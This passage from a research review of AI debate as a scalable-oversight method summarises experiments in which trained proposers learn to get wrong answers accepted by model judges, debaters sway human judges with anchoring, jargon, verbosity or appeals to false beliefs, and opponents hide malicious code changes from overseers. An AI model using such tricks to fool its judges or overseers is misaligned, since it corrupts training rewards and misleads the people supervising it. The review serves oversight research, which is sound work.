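Judges accept some wrong answers even before training, so Wang measured how much worse this became. If a judge accepts a share FPR₀ of wrong answers at the start and a share FPR later, the fooled fraction is

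h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀).

The fooled fraction is the share of wrong answers of the kind the judge initially rejected that it now accepts. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 22% of the larger proposer's wrong answers at first and 54% late in training, so the fooled fraction was (0.54 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or about 0.41.

### Better judges accepted fewer new mistakes

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less late in training. Wang measured this initial ability by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between initial AUC and the fooled fraction late in training was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

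Four of the judges faced both proposers:

| Judge | Steps until h reached 0.5 (smaller, larger proposer) | h late in training (smaller, larger proposer) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 19, 21 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 39, 46 | 0.83, 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26, 37 | 0.82, 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 192, 90 | 0.37, 0.41 |

Wang chose two of these combinations to test the gap hypothesis before training any proposer against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. That judge was 6.3 times as large as the smaller proposer, while the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times as large as the larger one. The first judge also had the bigger lead in skill, as measured by its AUC and the proposer's accuracy. If a bigger lead protects a judge, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, the proposer fooled the first judge after 26 steps and the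 second after 90. In another pair of combinations, the proposer also fooled the judge with the bigger lead sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

The factor of 3.5 probably exaggerates the difference, because the threshold used, a fooled fraction of 0.5, is just above the level at which the 7-billion-parameter judge settled. With a threshold of 0.3, the factor is 2.6.

The table also shows what happens when the judge stays the same and the proposer becomes more capable, which bears more directly on the worry about a fixed human judge. Against the first three judges, the larger proposer took slightly longer to succeed, although some of these differences could be chance. Against the strongest judge it succeeded sooner, but the smaller proposer's 192 steps are an estimate, because three of its four runs ended before reaching the threshold. With the lower threshold, the two proposers took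 49 and 45 steps. The larger proposer therefore had no consistent advantage in fooling a judge.

### Why 12 combinations don't settle the question

Wang concludes that the experiment can't formally separate the two hypotheses. The gap is measured as the judge's AUC, on a logarithmic scale, minus a constant for each proposer, so with only two proposers, the gap and the judge's ability mostly rise and fall together. Ability predicted the fooled fraction better than the gap did (−0.69 against −0.30), but the uncertainty range for the difference between these correlations just reaches zero. That range is also too narrow, because it treats the 12 combinations as independent when many share a judge or a proposer.

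A bigger limitation for debate is that nearly all the judges were at least as large as the proposer. The results suggest that a large lead over the proposer doesn't protect an unreliable judge, but debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters. The one smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, had 0.39 times as many parameters as the larger proposer but was barely weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the proposer's 61%. Exploiting it took about as long as exploiting the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so there was no sign that the gap mattered. But both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, which left little room for a difference in how badly they were exploited.

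Testing the gap hypothesis for debate would require training proposers and critics of several sizes against one judge weaker than all of them. If the judge's verdicts deteriorated faster with each larger pair of players, a fixed human judge would probably become less safe too.

### What the judges let through

No combination of proposer and judge improved accuracy on new mathematics problems by more than 4 percentage points, even though the judges accepted more and more answers. For example, the share of the smaller proposer's answers that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% after 150 steps. With the weakest judges, the smaller proposer's accuracy fell from 33% to below 10%.

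To check whether the judges were the problem, Wang repeated the training with rewards for correct answers instead. The larger proposer's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts were probably why it had not improved before. The smaller proposer gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. It may have been unable to learn much from such short training whatever the reward, so its results are weak evidence about whether a better judge would have helped it learn mathematics.

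The accepted mistakes could be very simple. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger proposer correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the total is 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge, the most reliable of the eight, accepted this with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

Wang examined 220 accepted answers, 20 from each of 11 combinations. In 127 the first mistake was a wrong approach, in 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 the proposer had misread a quantity. These are ordinary mistakes, whereas in Kenton and colleagues' experiment the proposer invented imaginary judges and critics. A critic could have exposed the wrong sum in one sentence. But a critic trained to win might have learned to dispute correct sums too, and a judge that can't add three numbers would struggle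 to tell which objections were valid.

The judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning, which probably made them unusually easy to fool. Size wasn't a reliable guide to their quality. The larger judge in each family ended up less deeply fooled, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction against the smaller proposer was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

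A judge's initial accuracy can also mislead developers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw a model exploits depends on both how often the model produces each kind of answer and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In one comparison, their models exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. This suggests that developers have to test a judge together with the model it will train.

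### When a weaker judge can use a stronger critic

A gap between the players and the judge may also be useful, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to contribute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* supports this with experiments on untrained debaters. The proposer answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, the critic decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged the answer. In some pairings, the judge could solve far fewer of the tasks than the players could, unlike in Wang's experiment.

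The results are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. With the same four counts as in the MCC (TP and FN for correct answers accepted and rejected, TN and FP for wrong answers rejected and accepted),

macro-F1 = ½ · [2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN)].

If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, the average of its F1 scores on correct answers (0.86) and wrong ones (0).

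Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Tasks solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Verdicts with the judge's own check (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
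| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking than it did without a critic, tending to summarise the critic's claims instead.

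The Gemini pairing had by far the largest gap in solving ability, but debate helped it about as much as it helped the other pairings. A weak problem-solver can apparently still be a good enough judge if it can check the critic's specific objection. On a logic puzzle, for example, the critic can point to a square in one of the grids that contradicts the proposer's rule.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. Accepting wrong answers is also the type of mistake that grew in Wang's experiment, so a critic might have slowed the exploitation there.

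The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may explain the result just as well. Protocol details matter too. In earlier experiments on code and reasoning, Elasky and Nakasako let each debater choose its own position, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 experimental conditions. The judges often endorsed a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong.

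Trained critics may behave very differently from Elasky and colleagues' critic, which was free to agree with a correct answer and gained nothing by attacking it. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, which helps only if the critic is honest. Self-play can reward the critic each time the judge rejects an answer, and a judge that follows a trained critic this closely could be easy to mislead.

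### Extrapolating to much stronger debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the gap grows. They treat oversight, the supervision of a stronger AI system by a weaker one, as a game between an overseer and an opponent. Each model receives one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent, and the overseer's chance of winning is

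p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the opponent's. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how each rating changes with a model's general ability. They measured general ability by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. Two debaters defended opposing answers for three rounds, and the judge tried to pick the right one. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debates between more capable models were no harder to judge. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth set, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with capability.

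The verdicts depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters', which fits the judge-reliability hypothesis. One likely reason is that a more capable debater also argues better for the correct answer. By contrast, in a game where the opponent hid a malicious change in a computer program, the opponent's ability mattered more than the overseer's. More capable opponents did much better, mainly because more of their changes worked, while more capable overseers did only slightly better.

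Engels and colleagues estimate that, for a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% in the three other games they studied. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a debater at random is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the comparison makes debate look much better than it is. The 51.7% estimate also assumes the best possible use of intermediate overseers, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

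The estimate depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models Engels and colleagues tested differed by at most 274 points, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. They assume that the lines stay straight and that neither side's skill levels off. They also used only 20 questions from each set. Votes on chatbot replies partly reflect taste rather than ability.

The flat line for debaters is the most encouraging part of the study, but the researchers had only prompted these models to debate and had not used a judge's verdicts to train them to win. More capable models might learn a judge's weaknesses faster during training, in which case the line would slope upwards and a fixed judge would become less safe.

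## How human judges err in debates

Debate is meant to let people supervise AI systems, so the judges that matter most are human, and they make many mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow training, but debaters can learn to trigger mistakes that follow a pattern. A model trained to predict people's verdicts would probably learn the same pattern.

Judges' errors show a pattern if different people make the same mistake about the same debate, or if verdicts change when researchers alter something irrelevant to who is right. Most experiments with human judges have measured only how often the judges are right, so they give indirect evidence about these patterns.

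### Debates between skilled people

The earliest results came from two experiments in 2022, in which Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions from QuALITY. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that these debates were short and lacked full access to the information.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result from longer debates between skilled people. Twelve of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. As in the later experiments on QuALITY, only the debaters could read the story. The judge could question them and chose when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

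When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less from the story than people did, and it argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate's advantage therefore depends partly on how well the consultant can argue for a wrong answer.

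The judges also reported a probability for each answer. A judge who gave the correct answer probability p scored log₂ p, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the session. Giving both answers 50% and stopping at once scores −1, while being 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.3. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people. The consultancy judges were right about three quarters of the time, but they would have scored better on average by giving both answers 50% and stopping at once. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 of their score, so the rest of the shortfall comes from confident mistakes.

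Overconfidence is a problem for training because some developers, such as Arnesen and colleagues, use the judge's confidence as the reward. Debate reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. When judges of debates between people were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues read every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes. One verdict could have several.

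| Cause | Wrong debate verdicts | Wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
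| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

Some of these errors look close to random. A judge who misreads a question, for example, probably helps each side about equally often. False intuitions are more worrying, because many people are likely to share them and a debater can learn which ones they are. A debater could also exploit a judge who stops early by putting its most impressive claim in the first speech, so that the judge might decide before hearing a reply. Michael and colleagues point out that requiring at least one more round would easily fix this.

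The percentages come from only about 25 wrong debate verdicts, so a single verdict moves them by about four points. The judges also had no reason to favour either answer beforehand, whereas people already have opinions on many important questions. In 91% of the debates, the judges' initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge answered true or false, then heard GPT-4o argue for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant, and answered again. The judges could ask questions, and the debaters cited sources.

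| Judges | Debate: right before, after | Consultancy: right before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The 15.2% reported for mainstream judges in the study's summary is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, not the gain from debate alone. About half of it arises because consultancy lowered their accuracy. For sceptics, the corresponding difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

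The damage from consultancy came largely from judges who gave up correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it about 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. With an opponent present, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy. Here the opponent kept judges from falling for a one-sided case, as expected under the original argument for debate.

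Debate was less successful at correcting mistakes that judges were sure of. It corrected 62% of wrong answers when the judge's initial confidence was low, 50% when confidence was moderate and 33% when it was above 70%. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident mistakes, though the difference could be due to chance.

A proposer might learn to use this. If most people confidently believe something false, defending it would often win, even against an opponent who presents the right evidence. In earlier work by Carro, Mester and colleagues, models already tended to choose the side they thought the judge would prefer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn more generally that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in supervising AI. Recchia also studied how far debate can help with this supervision, with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, in *Investigating the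 limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

### Claims about unfamiliar science

People have weaker opinions about topics they know little about. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied debates on such topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 participants and claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims.

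About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone might think that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In this example, the true statement was that in the 1970s the US government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest, which fits the mistaken belief better. After reading a debate over the two statements, participants chose again.

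Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't.

These changes in accuracy are weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than they appear, because the groups started ten points apart. The debate group began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two statements. If its members had guessed again, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Final accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, this difference could also be due to chance.

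Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who answered about the statement they had read about. This is only weak evidence that people learned something about the topic, because 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

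Judges' confidence somewhat predicted whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61.3% of final answers were right. Keeping only the answers with at least 75% confidence raised this to 74%. Requiring 85% confidence added only one more point and left 28% of the answers. Khan and colleagues had much more success with a similar filter when debaters could quote from a story, which suggests that people's confidence is more reliable when they can see decisive evidence. In training, a filter would also give debaters another reason to make judges feel certain.

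### Votes and group discussions

Juries can reduce random errors but not mistakes that all the jurors share, so how much voting helps is some evidence of which kind of error people make. Carro and colleagues calculated how accurate their participants would have been if they had voted in small groups. Majority votes would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

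Voting was reported as the most successful group method, but most of the improvement came from the debate. After the debate, individuals were right 61.3% of the time. Majority voting raised this only to 62.5%, and weighted voting added about four points. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 67% of the time. The majority vote may have fallen short of this because people tended to make the same mistakes, but there were too few groups to rule out chance.

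Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, then was 62.2% after three to ten minutes of discussion. Other participants deliberated with two AI models that each argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

### Model judges in the same debates

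The same study gave the debates to model judges, with very different results:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains by people and GPT-5.2 and the loss by Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data already, so a debate gave them little new information and could only confuse them. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, did no better than guessing on questions it had mostly been able to answer before. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

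To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Overall accuracy rose by about seven points for GPT-4o and ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so these results may partly measure how each model resolved that conflict.

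Experiments with panels of models showed how much a jury depends on its members being different. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, those in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority only 5% of the time. The discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when the judges didn't have to agree, those in the minority who started with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time.

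Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did benefit from discussion, improving from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different simulated backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges made no reliable difference.

### Rhetorical techniques that shift verdicts

Unlike these studies, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied the style of an argument to test whether this changed verdicts. The experiment used 369 participants and four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Both sides presented the facts, then their arguments, then rebuttals.

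The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal with one of four techniques:

- Anchoring changes where information appears, so that an early impression influences how the judge takes in the rest.
- Fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position, rely on the judge overlooking bad reasoning.
- Jargon makes an argument sound more expert without adding substance.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer.

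Each technique was applied to the correct side in some debates and to the incorrect side in others. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit.

Taken together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. To calculate this, Liu and colleagues fitted the model

P(first speaker wins) = σ(α + βX),

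where σ is the logistic function and X is 1 if the first speaker uses a technique, −1 if the second speaker does and 0 if neither does. The constant α captures how often the first speaker wins anyway, and β captures the effect of the techniques. The shift is then

½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

In the raw results, the first speaker won 67% of debates when using a technique and 50% when the second speaker used one. Half of this 17-point difference is 8.5 points, close to the model's estimate.

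No single technique had a statistically significant effect:

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The similar estimates suggest that all four techniques may work, but there were too few participants per technique to be sure of any of them. The longer version used to test verbosity also included an additional supporting reason, so some of verbosity's apparent effect could be a sensible response to a stronger case.

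### How far the 8.6 points apply to real debates

The researchers tested every rewritten debate on six model judges before showing it to people. They kept a rewrite only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from arguments already known to sway a model, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness may sway people less. But training against a model judge selects arguments in a similar way, so the result is relevant to debaters trained like this and suggests that some of what fools models also fools people.

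The second feature is that the opponent's speeches were unchanged from the original debate. The opponent was therefore rebutting an argument that the judge never saw, and could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can influence judgements "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but the opponent in their experiment had no chance to respond to the technique. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques, but not whether a capable opponent could protect them, which is the main disagreement between supporters and critics of debate.

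One result suggests that exposing a technique might help. The 88 participants who correctly said which side was biased chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have rejected a side first and called it biased later.

The judges were not good at finding the culprit either. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or around 52% overall, since the two orders were about equally common. Using one of the techniques therefore seems to have helped a side more than being right did. This is partly because the puzzles were hard, as the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of each story found most suspicious.

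Liu and colleagues treat the difference between 63% and 41% as evidence that people favour the first speaker. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first pair may just have been easier to solve. Four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. The researchers suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence. This might help, although physical evidence may have been more useful in the stories that were easier to solve.

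### Applying results from model judges to people

The main debate training runs, by Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, all based their rewards on a model's verdicts. Live human verdicts could in principle be used instead, but the cost of collecting thousands of them is an obstacle. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a set-up in which a person's confidence sets the reward.

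Kenton and colleagues describe the models in their 2024 experiments as stand-ins for human judges. How well a model fills this role depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as people, which similar accuracy doesn't guarantee. In the COVID-19 study, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and GPT-4o, judging without an assigned personality, was right 69.8% of the time. They gave the same verdict in 67.9% of cases, compared with the 58% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

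If these three figures describe the same debates, the person and the model were both wrong in about 14 out of 100, only the person was wrong in 16, and only the model was wrong in 16. The model therefore shared a little under half of people's mistakes and made about as many that people did not make.

Rahman and colleagues found that giving the models personas based on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs didn't make them better stand-ins for human judges in debates. Agreement with people was 66.1% with personas, slightly lower than without them. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. This would be useful if the goal were correct judgments, but it makes the model a worse guide to people's mistakes.

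Debaters trained against a model judge could learn tricks that don't work on people. A person may also be fooled where the model isn't, so a run in which the model stays reliable doesn't show that a person would have. Training the judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, should bring its mistakes closer to people's, including the ones that debaters can exploit.

Researchers could test whether debaters learn to mislead people without collecting human verdicts throughout training. They could train debaters against a model judge, then have people judge debates from the beginning, middle and end of the run. Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison for models trained without an opponent and found that people accepted more wrong outputs after training. If people became less accurate over the run while the model judge did not, the debaters would have learned to mislead people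 in a way the model judge can't detect.
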